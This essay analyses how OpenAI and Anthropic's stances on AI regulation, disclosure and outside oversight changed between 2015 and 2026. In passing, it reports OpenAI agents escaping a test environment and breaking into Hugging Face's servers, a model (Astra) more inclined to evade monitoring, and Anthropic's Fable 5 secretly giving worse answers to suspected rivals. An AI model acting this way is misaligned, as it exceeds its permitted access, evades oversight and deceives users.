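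Some of his examples are unfair to Anthropic. He mentions Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI and a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud, but neither belongs in Anthropic's prospectus. The public can also read what investors read. Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures as a reason to scrutinise it more closely than less open competitors, so this information reaches people with power over the company.

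His main point is still correct, and limited liability makes it stronger. A shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, so an accident that bankrupts Anthropic can be as bad for an investor as one that kills a million people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. If that happened, investors would have one more uninsured loss, and nobody could compensate anyone else who was harmed.

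SEC staff can question whether a company has disclosed a danger properly, but they don't decide whether the company should be allowed to create that danger. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the document's accuracy.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct materially affects, including people who own no shares. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that requirement, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth (about 24,000 shares at the offering price), whichever is less. A non-shareholder harmed by Claude might sue over the injury, but she could not make the directors explain how they had weighed her interests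 against the shareholders'.

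## OpenAI's position on regulation from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's position on regulation should change with Altman's vision of AI if that vision determines it, and with the company's incentives if interest does. OpenAI is a good test case because Altman was publishing both forecasts and policy proposals before he had an AI company to run. But visions and incentives often change together, and then the history can't separate their effects.

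| Date | What OpenAI's leaders said about AI | What they said or did about oversight | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably humanity's greatest threat, but decades away | Altman asks every government to regulate it | OpenAI does not exist yet |
| April 2018 | A late race to AGI could leave too little time for safety | The charter promises help to a careful rival that is close to AGI | OpenAI is a nonprofit with little to sell |
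| May 2023 | AI could outdo experts in most fields within ten years | Altman asks the Senate for licences and audits | ChatGPT is six months old |
| August and September 2024 | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away | OpenAI opposes a California safety bill | Rivals have nearly caught up, and OpenAI is raising billions |
| First half of 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Altman tells the Senate that government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Trump is president, and a Chinese company has a strong model |
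| September 2026 | No company can responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer | OpenAI's chief scientist favours binding rules | OpenAI's AI agents have broken into another company |

Altman reversed his position on government approval between May 2023 and May 2025, while his forecast barely changed. This period is therefore the most informative about whether his forecast explains his position.

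### What Altman wanted in 2015 and 2023

Altman explained why he feared superhuman AI in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the United States and all other governments to regulate its development. He wanted a new agency because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Beyond some point in development, the rules might require companies to work only on computers cut off from any network, to have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of their code. At the end of the post, he thanked Amodei "especially" for reading drafts.

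Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that technology is often over-regulated, so he was making an exception for AI. But he gave up little by proposing regulation, since he expected the machines it covered to be decades away. The title of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests that the idea was already fashionable. He also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and most founders would count themselves among the good guys.

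Some people worried that regulation would let another country build superhuman AI first. Altman replied that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" of American companies.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 committed it to developing AGI in a way that "benefits all of humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Unusually, the charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI has not yet done this for any rival. Doing so would be a major sacrifice, but the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified and gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise.

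By 2023 Altman was asking for enforcement. AI Impacts (2023) collected that year's policy statements by OpenAI and its leaders. In February OpenAI said it was important for developers to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In May a senator asked Altman which reforms he would make if the decision were his. Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. Models would also have to pass specific safety tests, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves onto the internet. Independent experts would check whether the models had passed.

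In Bovens's terms, this was a forum that could impose severe consequences, and Altman was offering to appear before it. In 2023 he used the prospect of AGI to argue for more regulation, contrary to Belsunces Gonçalves's argument that talk of AGI makes regulation seem obsolete. He may not have been sincere, because Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers could apply to a company of OpenAI's size.

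Altman avoided the subject of extinction when he testified before a Senate committee on television, though. Senator Blumenthal said that his own biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs and asked Altman for his. Altman talked only about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, told the senators that this was not really Altman's worst fear and that they should find out what was. Altman then spoke vaguely of significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the statement on the risk of extinction. If he was using that fear to impress people, it is odd that he didn't mention it at the hearing.

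### Strict rules for the next model, light ones for this one

OpenAI opposed some regulation before 2023, so the dates don't support the view that it wanted regulation in 2023 and had changed its mind by 2024. In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent European officials a paper, which Time magazine published in June 2023. The EU was considering whether its AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought heavy legal obligations. OpenAI argued against this, writing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The company told Time that policymakers had asked for its comments, which may well be true but doesn't explain the position it took.

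OpenAI was resisting strict duties for its current product eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI in May 2023. On May 24, eight days after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within two days.

OpenAI's own proposals make the same division. That May it recommended an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants, but it wanted companies to be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The blog Jabberwocking quoted this passage and called the plan pie in the sky, arguing that superintelligence was nearly 20 years away and Altman proposed to regulate nothing else. That estimate now looks much too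 long, but the criticism was good, because a rule that only starts to apply in 20 years places no burden on a company today.

The division is reasonable in principle, because a low-risk chatbot doesn't need the kind of inspections that nuclear facilities do. Altman told the senators that licensing was for models "above a crucial threshold". If this was OpenAI's real reason, it should have supported a bill that set a high threshold.

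California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model had at the time. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. The bill was less strict than the regulation Altman had called for, because it did not require developers to get a licence.

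OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. He argued that the federal government should make such rules because national security was at stake. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so companies that left the state would still be covered. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticized Altman: "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

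Kwon's best reason is the argument about the federal government, which is consistent with Altman's request for a national agency in 2023. It can also be tested against what Altman said when he returned to the Senate in May 2025.

### The reversal of 2025

At a hearing on May 8, 2025, Altman said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. He had asked the federal government for a licensing agency two years earlier. Two months before the hearing, OpenAI had proposed to the White House that companies be exempt from state AI laws if they worked with the federal government voluntarily. Kwon's letter had implied that OpenAI wanted the federal government to make the rules instead of California, but the proposal would have removed the state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones.

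Altman still expected superintelligence soon, so a change in his forecast can't explain this. But OpenAI's revenue had grown from about $28 million in 2022 to about $3.7 billion in 2024, and competitors now had models about as good as its own. Donald Trump had also taken office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. On Trump's second day in office, Altman stood beside him to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Asking for a licensing agency that spring would have annoyed Trump, a partner OpenAI needed.

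China's AI had also advanced, and Altman himself gave this as his reason for changing position. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best public one. Altman had set aside the argument about competition from a rival state in 2015 because America's lead was huge, and he could reasonably reconsider it once that lead shrank. But he had also told senators in 2023 that America could use its power over the supply of chips to bring other countries into a common system. America still had that power in 2025, but he was no longer proposing to use it for that purpose.

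A defender of the conviction explanation could say that Altman's vision had changed in a way that dates don't capture. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single sudden moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Someone who believes this will worry less about any one release, and so see less need for a licence. I give this argument less weight because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 seven months before it announced this change of view. It had also argued for gradual deployment in February 2023, three months before Altman asked for licences, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two then.

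OpenAI accepted some binding rules. In July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gave it a recognised way of complying with the AI Act. But the Act was already law, so signing the code does not show that OpenAI supported it.

### Brockman's money and the subpoenas

Greg Brockman and his wife gave millions of dollars to Leading the Future, the political committee that set out to defeat Alex Bores. He also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. The money was his own, not OpenAI's, but he told Wired in February 2026 that he saw the donations as serving the company's mission. In 2018 he wrote that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity, so he may sincerely see the donations as part of that duty.

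Leading the Future says it opposes state laws because AI companies need one national standard instead of fifty. That reason applies poorly to Bores's bill, which New York's governor signed in December 2025 after amending it to resemble a law California had passed in September. OpenAI expressed support for the amended law while still asking for a federal one, yet the company's president was helping to pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. The campaign might still make sense as a warning to legislators who were considering something stricter.

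In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers in the case against Musk subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the California law. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

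Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. The question was fair to ask Encode, and lawyers in a lawsuit this large do ask for more than they need. But OpenAI also demanded that the Midas Project, a watchdog that had taken no part in the case, list everyone it had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon's reason does not explain that demand. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

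A company that suspects its critics of working for a competitor will not regard them as a legitimate forum, and legitimacy is part of felt accountability. But OpenAI's richest competitor was suing it, which was a much more ordinary reason for suspicion than any belief about the end of history.

### Binding rules in September 2026

In May 2026 the government announced new agreements to test AI models before their release, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier approach. OpenAI renegotiated the testing agreement it had made in 2024. In July OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Representative Casar's office published a letter to OpenAI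 noting that the break-in apparently happened several days before the company knew about it.

On September 6 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling up at maximum speed "for much longer". He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and, Nolan reports, binding rules that might make every company proceed more carefully.

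Pachocki's public position is the best evidence in OpenAI's record for the conviction explanation. It contradicted the administration, whose treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said two days later that America could not pause because China wouldn't. Pachocki also took it while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Something had made the danger more vivid to him, and his position was stricter than the one Altman had taken in 2025.

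But OpenAI's incentives had also changed. After its agents broke into someone else's servers, the company could expect new rules, and it was better off helping to write them than fighting them. Pachocki's essay may also have reassured his own staff, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the break-in, but on August 28, nine days before the essay, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki could reply that "much longer" hadn't arrived yet, and that he thinks stronger AI is needed to make later AI safe.

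Lobbying on particular bills would be better evidence of OpenAI's position than an essay is. Bores wrote that September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores was Leading the Future's first target, so he is hardly neutral. Mandatory outside audits were one of the three reforms Altman had asked for in 2023. If Bores is right, OpenAI was resisting them in the states at about the time its chief scientist was asking for binding rules. The chief scientist probably didn't direct the lobbying, and may have disagreed with it.

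On September 29, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists independent audits and "robust internal controls" among them, and says the country will stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing a voluntary accord doesn't prove that Pachocki was insincere, because OpenAI can't make Congress pass a law.

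Senators sought more specific answers from OpenAI in a letter of September 9, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published. They asked why the company had released its new model, Astra, after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more inclined to evade monitoring. They also asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Blumenthal had asked Altman about his nightmares three years earlier, but he was now asking about things that had already happened, which is much closer to what Bovens means by accountability.

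### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

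Each of the three gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, aloud and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
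- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and, according to the joint letter the three published on October 8, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies on handling information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not say what any of the researchers had done.

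Either side could be right. An investigation that begins with one leak may well turn up unrelated breaches, and a company with powerful models has real secrets to protect. But a company that wanted to get rid of three troublesome people would also look for any breaches it could find. Wang's case fits badly with the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with METR, unless the email was a pretext. OpenAI could settle much of this by showing its evidence to an independent reviewer, even if privacy prevents it from publishing the details.

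OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had dismissed two researchers, one from a safety team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left that year and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators had asked OpenAI about its policy on retaliation and whether it let independent experts test its systems before release. These repeated disputes suggest that OpenAI guards information closely, though companies without any theory of superintelligence do that too.

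The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Within six weeks, there was evidence to check this prediction against.

### How much the evaluators may see

On September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, so the researchers were wrong to fear that OpenAI would drop METR. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed.

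They were more accurate about access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

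Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should be glad that OpenAI embedded outside evaluators when nobody forced it to, but also say clearly that it fell short of Altman's promise. I think that is right. The four arrangements differ quite a lot. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than a forum. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. It will then publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

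That gives Apollo the power to question OpenAI and judge it in public, which is most of what Bovens requires, and OpenAI accepted this while preparing to sell shares. The weak point is OpenAI's control over what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would be allowed to report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what information was missing.

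## Anthropic's costly choices and its retreats

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise and, two days later, refused the Pentagon's terms for using its AI models. Critics tend to cite the withdrawal, while admirers cite the refusal. What either decision shows about the company's beliefs depends on how much Anthropic gave up and what it got in return.

### When a sacrifice is informative

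A costly act is stronger evidence than a statement because it is harder to copy. The economist Michael Spence made this point about job applicants in 1973, arguing that a degree helps an employer identify able people only if weaker candidates would find it too much trouble to get one.

Suppose an act costs a company C, earns it B in admiration, customers or recruits, and upholds a principle worth V to a sincere leader. The sincere leader will act if V + B is more than C, but the strategic leader will act only if B alone is more than C. The act tells them apart only when

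B < C < V + B

Suppose refusing a contract costs a company $200 million and brings publicity worth $50 million. A sincere leader who would pay $300 million to uphold the principle refuses, while a leader who cares only about money accepts. Both refuse if the real cost is only $30 million, or if the publicity is worth $250 million, because the publicity then covers the cost. If the government bans the sale, neither has a choice. So a sacrifice may not show sincerity if it cost less than it appeared to, paid for itself in reputation, or was forced on the company. What counts is the costs and benefits the leader expected when deciding, which may differ a good deal from the actual ones.

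The same calculation limits what we can infer from a retreat. If refusing cost $400 million, both leaders would take the contract, including the one who cared, so observers could not tell them apart from that choice.

Even a ruinous sacrifice for a principle is not evidence that a leader would let anyone overrule him. A conscientious objector who goes to prison has proved that he is sincere, but he has also put his own judgement above the government's. Anthropic has given much more evidence that it would make sacrifices for its principles than that it would let others overrule it.

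### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

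Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before publicly applied to an American firm, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to sell shares. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

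The contract alone was a small loss, worth less than 1% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised from investors that same February. The company told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk, but it needed to show serious harm to get an early order in its favour. In March it told its customers, whom it had reason to reassure, that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Both statements could be true, since a few military contractors might account for a lot of revenue.

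The refusal may have gained Anthropic as much as it cost. Press coverage presented Anthropic as a company people could trust, and investors raised their valuation of it from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. Most of that rise probably had other causes, such as fast-growing sales, and Amodei could not have counted on it in February. Hegseth implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. That could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that supply its computers. Anthropic answered that he had no legal power to do this, and that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

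Anthropic refused voluntarily, even though it could have lost far more than the contract and the benefit was uncertain. The refusal also followed from Amodei's January essay, in which he called domestic mass surveillance a red line. This is the strongest evidence of conviction in the company's record, although giving way so soon after the essay would have embarrassed him in front of his staff.

It is much weaker evidence about accountability. Anthropic was defending limits it had chosen itself, against officials who answer to an elected president. Amodei conceded part of their case in his March statement, writing that operational decisions belong to the military, not to any private company. Anthropic also took the dispute to judges who could rule against it, and Judge Gregory Katsas did, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop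 it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### Restricted releases and a forced shutdown

That spring Anthropic offered Claude Mythos, its strongest model, only to invited organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It had good reason for caution. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within the first weeks. By June about two hundred vetted organisations had access.

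The restriction may have cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon contract. The company reportedly expected $10.9 billion of revenue for the quarter. If open access would have raised revenue by a tenth for two months, Anthropic gave up about $700 million. But it gave up almost nothing if it lacked the computers to serve everyone anyway, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the exclusivity became a selling point.

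On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), a cloud analyst says that other developers might now hesitate to release a model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. The suspension was probably among Anthropic's most expensive events of the year, but it is not evidence of principle, because the government imposed it.

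Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction, under which it would give worse answers to anyone it classified as building a rival's frontier system. Researchers found the paragraph describing it in the model's 319-page safety document within hours, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the restriction "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place.

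Outsiders questioned the company, judged it and got it to change, which is accountability on a small scale. They could do so only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction somewhere. The episode also makes Katsas's worry about hidden changes seem less far-fetched, although the Pentagon had raised that worry months earlier, about different work.

Companies can skip voluntary checks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute still works closely with Anthropic.

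### Two California bills

Anthropic hedged on SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. That July, it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly wanted the state to hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused rather than enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. It argued that the science was too young for anyone to know which precautions to require. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

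The letter cost Anthropic no money, though it may have lost the company some goodwill in an industry that mostly wanted a veto. The July request is more revealing. Holding developers liable after the event is no use if the event is extinction, so a company that fears extinction might be expected to want the state to step in beforehand. Anthropic may simply have thought that California would intervene badly, but it was still asking the state not to overrule its safety decisions in advance.

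In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, which became law that month. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2026) says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform the law, so compliance required little that it wasn't already doing. Its rivals had to meet the same requirements, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

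The endorsement did have political consequences. A month later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In February 2026 the company nevertheless gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. That is a large sum, though only a tenth of the Pentagon contract, and a firm that expected regulation to hurt its competitors more than itself might have made the same donation. SB 53 also gives outsiders little power to overrule a developer. California can punish a company for breaking its own safety plan, but it can't reject the plan as inadequate.

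### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the promise it later withdrew, in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic the way Ulysses had his crew bind him to the mast, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

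Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the older text. They find that Anthropic dropped or weakened the following:

- its description of the policy as "a public commitment" to build and release no model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a promise to pause
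- the safeguards it had specified for two levels beyond current models (version 3.0 covers only the next level)
- its own commitment to security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model, which is now a recommendation to the whole industry
- its commitment to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher
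- radiological and nuclear weapons as risks that the policy covers

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. From the start, an escape clause let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. A 2024 revision extended the clause to any competitor about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

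Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had done little, and no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

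Keeping the promise could have cost Anthropic far more than defying the Pentagon. By June the company had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years, an average of $2.5 billion a quarter. If a pause left half of that computing power idle, Anthropic would waste about six times the value of the Pentagon contract each quarter, not counting the loss of any customers who left for a rival's newer model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that traders on a prediction market once put the chance of Anthropic ever pausing at roughly one in three, and by June 2026 put it at about 2%.

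So the retreat is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't believe its own warnings. A company that feared extinction might still drop the promise if it thought pausing alone would achieve nothing. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred others to act.

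The new policy is slightly better than the old one on outside scrutiny. Every three to six months, Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models, including powerful ones it uses only internally. If a model could double the pace of AI progress and the company has cut important information from the public report, independent experts must see the full version and publish their opinion of it. A later revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, demand such a review and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise a decision to release a model but can't reverse it. Williams and Freund still think the company is mostly "grading its own homework".

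### Slowing down if everyone does

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, three days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. The company writes that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever cheated could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would only "change who the front-runner is".

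Anthropic gives up almost nothing by making the offer unless its rivals accept it. If they do, each company gives up growth but none falls behind the others, and all of them spend less on a race that Doctorow thinks they would love to stop. A purely commercial company could therefore make the same offer. The insistence on verification is a little more informative, because a company that planned to cheat would prefer a vague pledge, although one that thought verification was impossible could safely demand it.

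The February policy does commit Anthropic to slow down alone in one situation. If it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The obligation ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Delaying would be a sacrifice, since an unmatched model could earn a great deal. However, Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met.

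Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". The June post gives the accusation some support, since much of it consists of figures on Claude's productivity, such as the share of code added to Anthropic's own software that Claude writes (more than 80%). But the post also proposes a way to halt the product, which advertisements don't usually do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached at least $345 billion in 2030, and investors who expected a pause would have paid less. A cynic could answer that investors didn't expect a pause, because it depended on so many other companies agreeing.

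When Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company told City AM that it had never hidden its view that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". This reply only partly answers the separate charge that the message is marketing, since a company could repeat a sales pitch as consistently as an honest view.

The Pentagon dispute is a better answer, because a company is unlikely to seek a security-risk label from its own government as marketing. Even so, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers and investors reward safety they can see, such as a public refusal that leads to a court case, and ignore restraint in decisions about training. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score in 2024 and again in 2025, with no apparent effect on the company's valuation.

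If this is right, we should expect Anthropic to keep visible promises and drop obscure ones, as it arguably did in February. But the promise it dropped, to pause, was also much more expensive to keep, which would explain the same pattern. A costly act that the company never publicised would distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders seldom hear of such acts.

### The draft federal bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes how the government would block a model. The process has four steps:

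1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department, without needing a licence, and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If they find an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
3. The department asks a federal court to block the model, and must make its own detailed case.
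4. The court decides "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and considers the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The danger must be foreseeable and imminent. It must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, but that danger might not count as imminent.

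Safety advocates disliked almost every step. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Nathan Calvin of Encode was "viscerally angry", partly because the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. The bill would also override state laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Hashim thinks could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe or for evaluators, though the rival FRONTIER Act would let regulators set standards for evaluators.

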